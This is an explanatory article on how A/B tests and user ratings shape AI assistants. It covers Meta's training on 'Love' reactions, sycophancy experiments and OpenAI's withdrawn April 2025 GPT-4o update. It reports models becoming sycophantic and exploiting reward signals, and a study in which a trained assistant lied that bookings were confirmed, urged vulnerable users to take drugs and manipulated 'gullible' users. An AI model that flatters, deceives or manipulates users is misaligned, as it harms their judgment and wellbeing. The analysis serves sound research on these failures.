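# Short-term metrics and A/B testing in AI product development

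## How A/B tests decide what users of AI products get

An A/B test, or online controlled experiment, randomly assigns users to two or more versions of a product and compares the results. Companies that make AI assistants use these tests to choose between versions of a model, its instructions, and the software around it. Most tests end within weeks, so companies compare versions by what they can count in that time, such as thumbs-up ratings, clicks, accepted suggestions, and return visits. Critics worry that relying on these counts favors answers that please users immediately over answers that serve them better later.

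### One change from proposal to launch

Suppose a company runs a chatbot with two million users. A product team wants to add one line to its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's first message. The line would instruct the model to begin by naming what is good about a plan or draft when a user shares one. The team expects people to find the chatbot more encouraging, but nobody knows whether they will use it more.

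The team can first test the new line in what Microsoft's *How to Evaluate LLMs* calls a "shadow experiment", in which both the old and new versions answer each message but the user receives only the old version's answer. The team learns what the new answers cost and how long they take, but not how users react to them, because users never see them.

For the live test, the company's software randomly picks 100,000 accounts and randomly splits them into two groups of 50,000. The control group keeps the old system prompt and the treatment group gets the new one. Each user stays in one group until the test ends. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the new line. Other methods can mislead. If the company gave everyone the new line and compared this week with last week, a school holiday could produce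 the whole difference. If it let users opt in, the keenest users would do so, and the groups would differ before the test began.

Over a week, 40.0% of the control group and 41.0% of the treatment group return the day after their first visit. The estimated *treatment effect*, the difference the change causes in a measured outcome, is one percentage point. With 50,000 users in each group, the standard error is √(0.40 × 0.60/50,000 + 0.41 × 0.59/50,000), or about 0.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.4 to 1.6 points. The interval excludes zero, so experimenters would call the effect statistically significant. The effect is an average, so some users may have liked the chatbot less.

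Before the test, the company chose a *launch criterion*, the metric or rule for deciding whether to release a change to everyone. It required a statistically significant rise in next-day return. Experimenters call a single metric used this way the overall evaluation criterion. The company also chose two *guardrail metrics*, which must not get worse even if the main metric improves. These are the time users wait for an answer and the share of answers in which an automated check finds factual errors. Both hold steady, and the company releases the new line to all two million users.

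Next-day return is also a *proxy metric*, an easily measured stand-in for an outcome that is hard or slow to measure. The company would like to know whether people's plans and drafts turn out better, or at least whether those people will still be customers in a year. A metric is a launch criterion if the company uses it to decide whether to launch, and a proxy if it stands in for something else, so one metric can be both. For example, a user might share a business plan with a serious flaw, receive praise for the plan's strengths, and return the next day. The test counts that return as a success, and no metric records it if the business fails eight months later.

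### Two real launch rules

Slingshot AI, which makes the mental-health chatbot Ash, has run tests much like the imagined one. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth et al., 2026) describes eight rounds of changes to Ash's system prompt. In each round, AI agents studied recent conversations and drafted new prompts, clinical experts reviewed the drafts, and one to three of them ran against the current prompt for about 48 hours. The version with the largest gain in next-day return won, whether or not the gain was statistically significant. Seven rounds produced a winner, but only two of the winning gains were significant at the usual 95% level.

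Ash's guardrails covered safety violations and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. In the fourth round, they changed the outcome by ruling out a prompt that asked for brevity. Its return rate was acceptable, but an automated check classed 13.78% of its messages as sycophantic, compared with 2.72% for the control. One of the two statistically clear winners on the return metric was a prompt labeled "Honest over agreeable", so the metric did not simply reward flattery.

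Zhu and colleagues say they would rather track symptoms of depression, but that requires questionnaires, which are a burden and which many users never finish. They used return visits as a proxy because the software logs them automatically. They consider the proxy adequate partly because heavier use of Ash was associated with greater improvement in symptoms. This could be because using the app improves symptoms or because people who are improving keep using it.

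*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, screens new models before launch. The team saves a snapshot of the model every 100 training steps and tests each one on 19 hand-picked cases. Promising snapshots go on to four larger benchmarks, then to trials by staff and human evaluators. Only those that pass reach an A/B test, which lasts between 5 and 14 days. To launch, a candidate must achieve the gain its developers intended without a statistically significant loss on any guardrail metric. A test can miss a real loss, so the team also delays a launch when the results are too uncertain to rule one out.

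An A/B test can aim to improve something other than how much people like the product. One Copilot test aimed to improve efficiency, and the new model cut the time before a suggestion appeared by 6.77%. The test's guardrail metrics did include users' behavior, but only over short periods. They tracked whether accepted code was still there after 30 seconds and after five minutes, and whether a user accepted suggestions on at least two different days.

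### How many tests, and how long

A platform with over ten million monthly users runs 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. Booking.com runs more than 25,000 a year, Microsoft about 100,000 and Meta hundreds of thousands.

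A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. The range is wide because people use a social network daily but book a holiday once or twice a year. Sigerson and colleagues also cite a 2019 paper covering 13 organizations, in which most experiments ran for two weeks or less. At least seven platforms run some single-feature tests for three months or longer, but these are exceptions because long tests are costly.

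The workshop's participants agreed that platforms care most about outcomes over quarters and years. Ordinary tests cannot run that long, so companies measure the *short-term effect*, which is the treatment effect during the test, and extrapolate to the *long-term effect*, which is the effect that remains after months or years. Participants also agreed that these estimates are one of several inputs to a launch decision.

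Most of this experience comes from social networks, shops, search engines and streaming services. Sigerson and colleagues say only that chatbots may have a similar problem, where the change is to the model or system prompt rather than to a ranking algorithm. The public evidence on AI assistants consists mainly of accounts of single products, such as Ash and Copilot, and of what companies spend on testing.

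In the largest known purchase of that kind, OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it would buy Statsig, a firm whose software runs A/B tests and controls which users see which features, for $1.1 billion in stock (Crouse, *OpenAI Buys Statsig for $1.1B*, 2025). Statsig's founder, Vijaye Raji, became head of product engineering for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. According to OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025), the software had already "played a central role in how we ship and learn quickly". Under a deal announced in May 2026, the analytics company Amplitude takes over Statsig's brand and customers, while the original team stays at OpenAI (MarTech, *Amplitude and Statsig deal raises questions for customers*, 2026). The purchase is good evidence that OpenAI tests a great deal and wants the expertise in-house, but neither the purchase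 nor the announcement shows which metrics decide a launch there.

### Selection and training

User metrics can shape a model in two ways. In *selection*, developers finish a candidate and release it only if its metrics are good. The imagined test, Ash and Copilot's live tests all work this way. In *training*, developers turn users' reactions into a score, called a reward signal, which makes the model more likely to give the kinds of responses that score well.

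A project at Meta shows the second route in detail. Users of the Meta AI chatbot attach a heart, or "Love" reaction, to about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict how likely a response was to earn a heart. They then trained a chat model using that prediction, together with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. For each prompt, the chat model generated four responses and was adjusted toward the one that scored best. Training ran for about 10,000 steps of 128 prompts each, or some 1.3 million prompts and 5 million responses. The team then ran one live A/B test comparing three versions of the model, trained with no weight, a small weight and a larger weight on hearts.

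Training can convey far more information about what users like than choosing between versions in an A/B test. Picking one version out of three conveys at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits. Picking one response out of four conveys at most 2 bits, and the training run did so 1.3 million times, for a maximum of 2.6 million bits. The model learned less than that about what users like, because the scores for helpfulness and safety supplied part of the information, many of the choices taught the model the same thing, and Han and colleagues added a penalty that kept the model close to its starting point. But even a thousandth of the maximum would be 2,600 bits, still far more than the A/B test could convey.

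Training is also more precise than A/B testing. A reward signal scores each response separately, while an A/B test measures the combined effect of everything in a version, good and bad. Training can also produce behavior that nobody proposed, whereas an A/B test can only compare versions that developers put forward. When Han and colleagues gave hearts too much weight in training, the model began ending responses with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The version with the larger weight on hearts received 28% more of them in the live test.

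Selection in any one test has a weak effect, but the effects accumulate. Ash's eight rounds together raised next-day return by an estimated 13%. (Compounding the winners' measured gains gives 29%, which is an overestimate because the largest of several noisy results is usually partly due to luck.) Selection can also determine how a model is trained. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Paid annotators supplied the main reward by ranking responses for how engaging they were. The team also used predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up to help choose training examples. It then tested each new version on live users for seven days, typically with 10% of traffic in each group, and measured how regularly and how much people used the characters.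 When the team compared two training algorithms, it adopted the one whose model people used more in such a test.

The live tests also exposed a training failure. A reward model scored the twelfth version's answers above its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, but among real users, regularity of use barely changed and depth of use fell by 2.9%. Training had optimized the model for the reward model's scores instead of users' satisfaction. A seven-day test can catch this error because it measures engagement directly in real users, but it would have passed a version that raised engagement at their expense.

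### The argument against short tests

The worry about short tests rests on four premises:

1. Companies choose between versions of AI products largely by what short tests show.
2. The measures that move in short tests respond to immediate pleasure.
3. For some changes, immediate pleasure and lasting benefit part ways.
4. Nothing else in the process reliably catches those changes.

If all four hold, AI products drift toward responses that please users immediately, even if nobody intends it. For example, of 100 proposed changes, 40 might please users and help them, 40 do neither, 10 please users but harm them in the long run, and 10 annoy users but help them. A short test that tracks pleasure perfectly would pass the first 40 and the 10 harmful ones, and reject the 10 that annoy users but help them. The product may well become more useful on balance, since the helpful launches outnumber the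 harmful ones. But the test's errors all favor pleasing users over helping them, and they add up over many rounds.

The first premise would be false if companies often overruled their tests, holding back versions that tested well or releasing versions that tested poorly. It would also matter much less if developers settled nearly all of a model's behavior earlier, through written guidelines and the judgments of paid annotators, so that the live test only chose between nearly identical versions.

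Evidence against the second premise would show short-term measures falling when an answer flatters and misleads, and rising when it is unwelcome but useful. This may vary by measure. A user can give a thumbs-up seconds after the response. A programmer who accepts bad code may discover the problem within minutes, and a user who returns another day has had at least a night to reconsider.

The third premise is hard to refute because it is limited to "some" cases. An effect that shrinks over time doesn't show that short tests mislead, because the company would still have made the right choice. Short tests mislead when there is a *sign reversal*, meaning that the short-term and long-term effects have opposite signs. The argument would be weak if reversals were too rare or too small to matter much. Long-term business data can only partly settle whether they are. A person may return for a year to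 a chatbot that gives bad advice, and the company's short-term and long-term metrics would both look good even though the user was worse off.

The fourth premise would be false if other checks caught most of the harmful launches. These checks could include expert review, automated tests for sycophancy, surveys weeks later and *holdout groups*, which are random groups of users from whom a company withholds a change for months or years. Users who notice the harm and leave could also alert the company, if they left quickly enough for it to see why. Ash's sycophancy check did catch a bad prompt, so such checks can work when someone has anticipated the danger. Because the premise includes the word "reliably", whether it is true depends on how many harmful changes get past every check. An update to GPT-4o did so in April 2025, before OpenAI withdrew it.

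## Thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side votes

*Explicit feedback* is a judgment a user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a choice between two answers. It comes closer than any other measure in a short test to asking users whether the product works. But a thumbs-up can mean that an answer was correct, useful or pleasant to read, and the company can't tell which from the click alone.

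A rating given within seconds tends to reflect how an answer made the user feel, unless the user can check the answer on the spot, as a programmer can by running code. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether noise from upstairs lets her end her lease early, and under her lease it does not. A chatbot that tells her only this is correct but doesn't solve her problem. One that also drafts a letter asking the landlord to release her if she finds a replacement is useful as well. One that tells her she has been remarkably patient and has every right to go may feel best, but could cost her two months' rent. She knows at once how an answer made her feel, but she won't know whether the letter was useful until the landlord replies, and she may never find out whether the legal advice was right.

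Users' hearts on Meta AI messages show the same mixture. Han and colleagues read a set of hearted messages and found encouragement, warm goodbyes, and factual answers that users apparently believed were correct.

### Who rates, and how rarely

Users rarely rate responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of how software developers used an assistant called Cider Chat, found thumbs ratings on about 200 of 36,000 exchanges, or 0.6%.

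Few users rate answers, and those who do are not typical. According to *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), users rate when an answer delights them or, far more often, when something breaks. For one product the paper cites, the share of good answers was 34% based on raw feedback and an estimated 83% after correcting for who rates.

If users rate honestly, they would have to be between nine and ten times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one to produce that gap. Let *q* be the share of good answers, *g* the chance that a user rates a good answer, and *b* the chance that a user rates a bad one. The share of ratings that are positive is then *qg* / (*qg* + (1 − *q*)*b*). Setting *q* to 0.83 and this share to 0.34 gives *b*/*g* ≈ 9.5. The 83% is itself an estimate, and the imbalance varies widely between kinds of interaction, so a company can't use another product's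 ratio to correct its own ratings.

An A/B test removes part of this problem. Both groups contain the same mix of complainers and enthusiasts, so a constant bias cancels out of the comparison. But a change to the product can alter which users leave ratings, and random assignment doesn't correct for that. For example, if 80% of answers are good in both versions, and users of the old version rate 1% of good answers and 5% of bad ones, then 44% of its ratings are positive. If the new version ends its answers with "Did that help?" and satisfied users become twice as likely to rate them, the positive share rises to 62% even though the answers are no better. Counting thumbs-ups per message wouldn't help, because that count would double.

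### Votes between two answers

A company can instead show a user two answers to the same message and ask which is better. ChatGPT has done this with some users. Because one person judges both answers, it no longer matters whether that person is generous or hard to please. But as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the winning answer is only better than the other one shown, and both may be wrong.

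The best-known public record of side-by-side votes comes from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two models and pick a winner. The site converts votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that model A beats model B is 1/(1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B)), where *s* is a model's score. In 2024, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, added terms to the exponent for differences in length and formatting, so that the scores would no longer reflect those advantages. It divided the difference between the two answers' lengths by their sum, so a 20-word gap counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520.

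Length influenced votes the most, far more than headings, bold type or lists. Adjusting for these features moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models of the time and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B. Arena's later analysis, *Sentiment Control*, adjusted for emojis and tone, and found that very cheerful answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

These figures don't show that voters were fooled, because a longer answer may win by explaining more. In that case, adjusting for length removes some real quality along with the padding. Both analyses are observational. To isolate the effect of length or cheerfulness, researchers would have to show people answers that differ only in that trait.

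### What happened when Meta trained on hearts

The Meta study comes closer to a causal test, because Han and colleagues increased the weight on one kind of feedback and measured what changed. They first chose which kind to use. Among new users, hearts and thumbs-ups were both associated with a higher chance of still being active 8 to 14 days after the first visit, and thumbs-downs with a lower one. Hearts had the strongest association, even after the team controlled for how much people used the chatbot on their first day. People who already like a chatbot may be more inclined both to give hearts and to return, so the association doesn't show that earning a heart makes someone stay.

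Next the team built a model to predict hearts. Each training example contained a response, up to ten preceding turns of the conversation, and a label for whether the user had given a heart. Because hearts are so rare, the team enriched the data until 10% of the examples had one. To check the predictor, they ran ten earlier versions of the chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts and compared the predictor's average score for each version with the hearts that version had earned in live tests. The correlation was 0.95, so the team could largely forecast a version's hearts before any user saw it.

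In the training that followed, the three versions differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, as scored by a model trained on expert annotators' preferences, and 0.3 on safety.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
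| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Chance might explain the smaller gain of 9.7%. Each version answered about a million prompts, and at one heart per thousand prompts, the baseline received roughly 1,000 hearts and the version with the weight of 0.1 received roughly 1,100. Han and colleagues calculated a p-value of 0.034 by treating every prompt as independent. But the test assigned users, not prompts, and one user who gives hearts freely can supply many of them, so the true uncertainty is larger. The 28% gain had a p-value of about four in a billion, so it would probably remain significant under a stricter calculation.

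People often give a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were about twice as likely as average to have one. The model learned this association and began saying affectionate goodbyes to people who weren't leaving. When hearts were weighted most heavily, it answered a user's gibberish with one farewell after another. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

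But the goodbyes can explain only a small part of the gain, so deleting every stray one would leave most of it in place. If "bye" doubles the chance of a heart, raising its frequency by two percentage points should raise total hearts by about 2%, not 28%. Most of the rest probably came from a change in tone, since the responses became more cheerful without becoming longer. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

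The predictor was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized the model for correctly refusing a dangerous request. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. They list retention and trust among the signals to try next. The 28% gain was in hearts, and it isn't evidence either way about whether people were better off.

### How people rate an adviser who takes their side

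Cheerfulness may be harmless, but sycophancy is more worrying because an adviser who always agrees can leave people more confident in a mistake. Lambert lists sycophancy among the biases that human judges bring to preference data, and describes it as harder to detect and correct than a preference for long answers.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants, that measured how people rate sycophantic advice and how it affects them. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized the poster's behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot was instructed either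 to side with them or not to, and the agreeable version endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

Across the experiments, participants rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they were 13% more inclined to come back with similar questions. They also ended the conversation 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects on judgment were larger in the imagined disputes, where conviction rose by 43 to 62%. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received agreeable advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

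One of the experiments varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, separately from whether it agreed with the participant. Agreement had a significant effect on rated quality, but warmth did not, so rewriting flattering advice in a drier style probably wouldn't fix the problem. Many participants also described the agreeable chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Users who feel vindicated may sincerely believe the answer was correct, so asking them to rate accuracy and enjoyment separately might not distinguish the two.

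This evidence strongly supports the premise that short-term measures respond to immediate pleasure, at least for personal advice, but it has limits. Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as endorsement. Some of the gap in ratings may therefore reflect dislike of criticism. In the live chats, nobody knew who had really been at fault, so some participants may have been right to become more confident. The experiments also recorded people's intentions right after the conversation, not whether they later apologized or came to think less of the advice.

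### Ratings of conversations that may mislead

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations from a working product, Anthropic's assistant Claude. They call a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. A transcript seldom shows any of this directly, so the researchers looked for *disempowerment potential*, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to disempowerment.

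They distinguished three kinds of distortion. Reality distortion includes cases where Claude confirms a user's belief in a government plot. Value judgment distortion covers users who let Claude decide whether they are good people, or whether a partner is "toxic". In action distortion, users hand over personal decisions, for instance by sending a romantic interest messages that Claude wrote, all unchanged. One Claude model filtered out conversations where distortion was unlikely, such as coding help, and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's.

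Severe cases were rare in 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025. Anthropic's summary of the research puts them at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Milder cases were more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each kind.

The ratings come from a different sample, which contains more than 500,000 interactions that users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues calculated the share of ratings that were thumbs-up in conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and compared it with the share in the whole sample. It was higher for all three kinds of disempowerment.

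They then looked at conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened. The thumbs-up share fell well below the baseline when users appeared to have acted against their own values or adopted judgments that were not theirs, but it stayed above the baseline when users had apparently come to hold false beliefs.

The evidence that people like such advice until they act on it is weaker than it appears. The classifier often identified a harmful action from the user's own regret, in phrases such as "it wasn't me". A user who writes that has already expressed dissatisfaction, so their thumbs-down is hardly a separate finding. The classifier would not count someone who sent Claude's message and was glad of it, because they would express no regret. The exception for false beliefs is more informative. Those users had noticed nothing wrong, so they had no reason to give Claude a low rating.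 Asking people later whether they regret a conversation would also miss these users for as long as they held the false belief.

The comparison also can't show that disempowering answers cause higher ratings, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply to the same message. People who bring a personal crisis to a chatbot may be grateful for almost any patient response, and may also be the most likely to hand over their decisions. Sharma and colleagues found similar patterns across subject areas, so the topic alone doesn't explain the result, but the type of user still could. Some high ratings may also be deserved, since a finished draft can be a good answer for someone who wants help wording a difficult message.

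Another experiment by the same team suggests that a developer can reduce the influence of raw ratings without reversing it. The team wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each, and scored the answers with a preference model, a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting the highest-scoring answers left the rate of disempowering replies roughly unchanged.

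### When only a few users reward bad behavior

All these results are averages, and an average can hide a small group of users for whom the product behaves very differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on ratings could produce this difference in behavior. They had other language models play the users of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, and rate its replies. Each round of training made the model more likely to produce conversations like those rated best and less likely to produce conversations like those rated worst.

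When every simulated user was open to manipulation, harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. A booking assistant whose reservation system had failed told users their table was confirmed, because they couldn't see the error and were pleased with the news. In therapy-like conversations, the model encouraged users to take drugs they were trying to quit.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward such encouragement, while the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to use notes about each user's character to tell the two groups apart. It helped an "independent" man find the causes of his anger, but told an almost identical man described as "gullible" that his family and staff were to blame.

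This model could easily pass a short test. Its average rating would rise, since the 2% would rate it higher and the other 98% would rate it no lower. It could also pass a guardrail for sycophancy. If 2% of users send 2% of the messages, flattering them every time raises the overall rate of sycophancy by at most two percentage points, whereas the prompt that Ash's check ruled out raised it by eleven. When Williams and colleagues ran standard sycophancy tests on the model trained with 2% vulnerable users, its scores were no different from those before training.

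Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Using another model to screen out harmful conversations did more, but the booking assistant then learned a subtler way to avoid bad ratings. It talked users out of making reservations instead of lying about them, for example by warning a film lover that subtitles can be tiring.

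The experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often. The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward bad advice, and in the 2% experiment the notes made vulnerable users easy to spot. The model sometimes had more trouble when the clues were subtler. Training also ran until ratings stopped rising, whereas Meta gave hearts limited weight alongside other goals. But developers do train on real users' ratings. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to GPT-4o's training in 2025, and many assistants now keep notes on their users across conversations.

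### What a thumbs-down is good for

Negative ratings are more useful than positive ones. A chatbot can earn a thumbs-up by being pleasant, but people seldom complain about an answer that did what they wanted. A thumbs-down therefore usually marks a real failure, often one the developers hadn't thought to test for. Users also know what they were trying to do, while a paid annotator reading the conversation afterwards can only guess.

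Dissatisfied users' messages fit this view. *WildFeedback* (2024) used criteria learned from thumb-rated chats to search 148,715 public conversations, and found dissatisfaction in 13,582 and satisfaction in only 5,447. The criteria for dissatisfaction include factual errors, missing detail and requests to redo the work. In Cider Chat, about 7% of developers' messages were negative and 1% positive. The angriest were along the lines of "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!", which developers usually write just after watching the code fail.

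Not every complaint points to an error by the model. *WildFeedback*'s criteria also include unrealistic expectations, and *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) considers two other possible causes of complaints, badly written prompts and refusals. A user may mark down a chatbot for rightly declining to help with something dangerous, or for giving a correct but unwelcome answer about a lease. If a model is trained to treat every complaint as an error, it will learn to avoid unwelcome truths. A company that has people read the complaints can separate real errors, such as broken code, from accurate answers that users disliked, and fix only the errors.

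Users complain only about failures they notice. If an assistant invents a restaurant reservation, the user has no reason to complain until she reaches the restaurant, and by then she may not go back to the chat to change her rating.

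## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Some of OpenAI's reviewers had sensed a problem before the launch, but the A/B test looked good and the company went ahead. The episode is a test of two premises of the argument: that companies choose between versions largely by the results of short tests, and that nothing else reliably catches the changes those tests misjudge.

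### How OpenAI reviewed new versions

Updates to GPT-4o often combined many small training changes, which engineers had first tested separately. The combined model then went through four kinds of checks, according to OpenAI's post-mortem *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch.

Offline evaluations scored the model's answers to fixed sets of prompts, covering subjects such as math and coding as well as personality. Experienced model designers also talked to it in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a release. Finally, a small number of users tried the model in an A/B test, which compared thumbs-up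 and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns.

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for model behavior, explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) points out that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

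Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymously. They report that the company began tracking usage metrics in early 2023, when Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, hired an audience-measurement firm. Turley recalled that colleagues were used to judging a system by how impressive it was and asked why it mattered whether people used it. By April 2025, the share of users returning daily or weekly had become an important measure.

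### The launch and the rollback

For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o and narrowed them to a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, a version that employees called HH stood out. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI has confirmed only that the users who tried the model seemed to like it. It has not published the size of either gain, the number of users or the length of the test.

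Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. A team member told the *Times* that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In OpenAI's milder account, some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

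Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal review. The difference matters for the fourth premise because if the testers had only a vague unease, their check failed to identify the problem, but if they had named the problem, the check worked and the decision-makers overruled it.

Either way, the first premise holds for this launch. OpenAI says it weighed the testers' doubts against good offline evaluations and A/B results, and decided to release the model because of the positive signals from users. It isn't clear that the A/B test would have been enough without the offline evaluations. The case is also weak evidence of how often companies favor metrics over testers' doubts. If OpenAI had dropped HH because its testers disliked it, outsiders would probably never have heard of it, since there would have been no scandal or post-mortem.

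The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. One user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage and began a full rollback on Monday, April 28, which took about 24 hours.

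OpenAI hasn't said whether average ratings or return visits fell after the release. The complaints came from those Hill and Valentino-DeVries call its "most vocal users", who may not have been typical. If most people still liked HH, OpenAI went against its metrics after three days of public ridicule, after declining to do so when its own experts advised it.

The rollback restored a version from late March called GG, which OpenAI described as more balanced. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI chose GG because reverting to an older version would have meant losing gains in math, science and coding.

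GG is better evidence for the fourth premise than HH. HH was so extreme that users caught it over a weekend, but GG had been live for about a month, and OpenAI made it the default again after learning of the problem. Hints had appeared in March, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. These people were delighted with the product, so a system that looked for dissatisfied users would not have found them.

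### Why training produced a flatterer

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

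An invented example shows how two changes can each pass a test and still do harm in combination. Suppose the model drafts a candid reply and a flattering reply to a weak business plan. The main signal scores the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. With weights of 0.75 for the main signal and 0.25 for the thumbs signal, the candid reply wins by 0.725 to 0.675. A second change then makes the main signal less discriminating, so it scores the flattering reply 0.7. Without the thumbs signal, the candid reply still wins, by 0.8 to 0.7. With both changes, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.725, and training will push the model toward flattery.

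OpenAI called its diagnosis an "early assessment" and said user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, teams examining HH reached a firmer conclusion, that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes only the thumbs signal, which would show how much of the flattery came from that signal.

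Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict thumbs ratings, and that this model was too easy for GPT-4o to exploit. He quotes the researcher John Schulman, who suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Someone who has just shared a business plan, unlike a paid annotator reading the same exchange, has a stake in hearing that the plan is good.

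The thumbs ratings also made the A/B test less independent of the training than it looked. OpenAI trained the model to earn thumbs-ups, then used thumbs ratings as one measure of whether the training had worked. If the model had learned to flatter because users rewarded flattery with thumbs-ups, it would score well in the test for the same reason. The return rate did not directly duplicate the training signal, but HH apparently did better on it too.

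### Training on side-by-side choices

The thumbs signal may have been only the newest way users' preferences reached the model. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, reports that OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on users' choices between two answers, which ChatGPT asked for millions of times a day. People involved in the training said the company called this LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces the article.

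Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on these choices improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. But when the company anonymously entered one on Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, it did far better than expected. Use of ChatGPT also rose, and one person who worked on the model called the rise in daily users a "'wow' bump". Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

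Training can give a model far more information about users' tastes than a choice among a few finalists can, so the model would have learned most of what it did from users before the April A/B test began. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the other finalists were less sycophantic than HH. If all the finalists had gone through the same training, a more cautious choice among them might have changed little.

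In its post-mortem, OpenAI mentions side-by-side choices as a measure in A/B tests but not as a source of training data. If the employees' account is right, the model would still have been trained to produce the responses users chose, even without the thumbs signal. That would also help explain why GG was sycophantic before the April update.

### What OpenAI promised, and what it later measured

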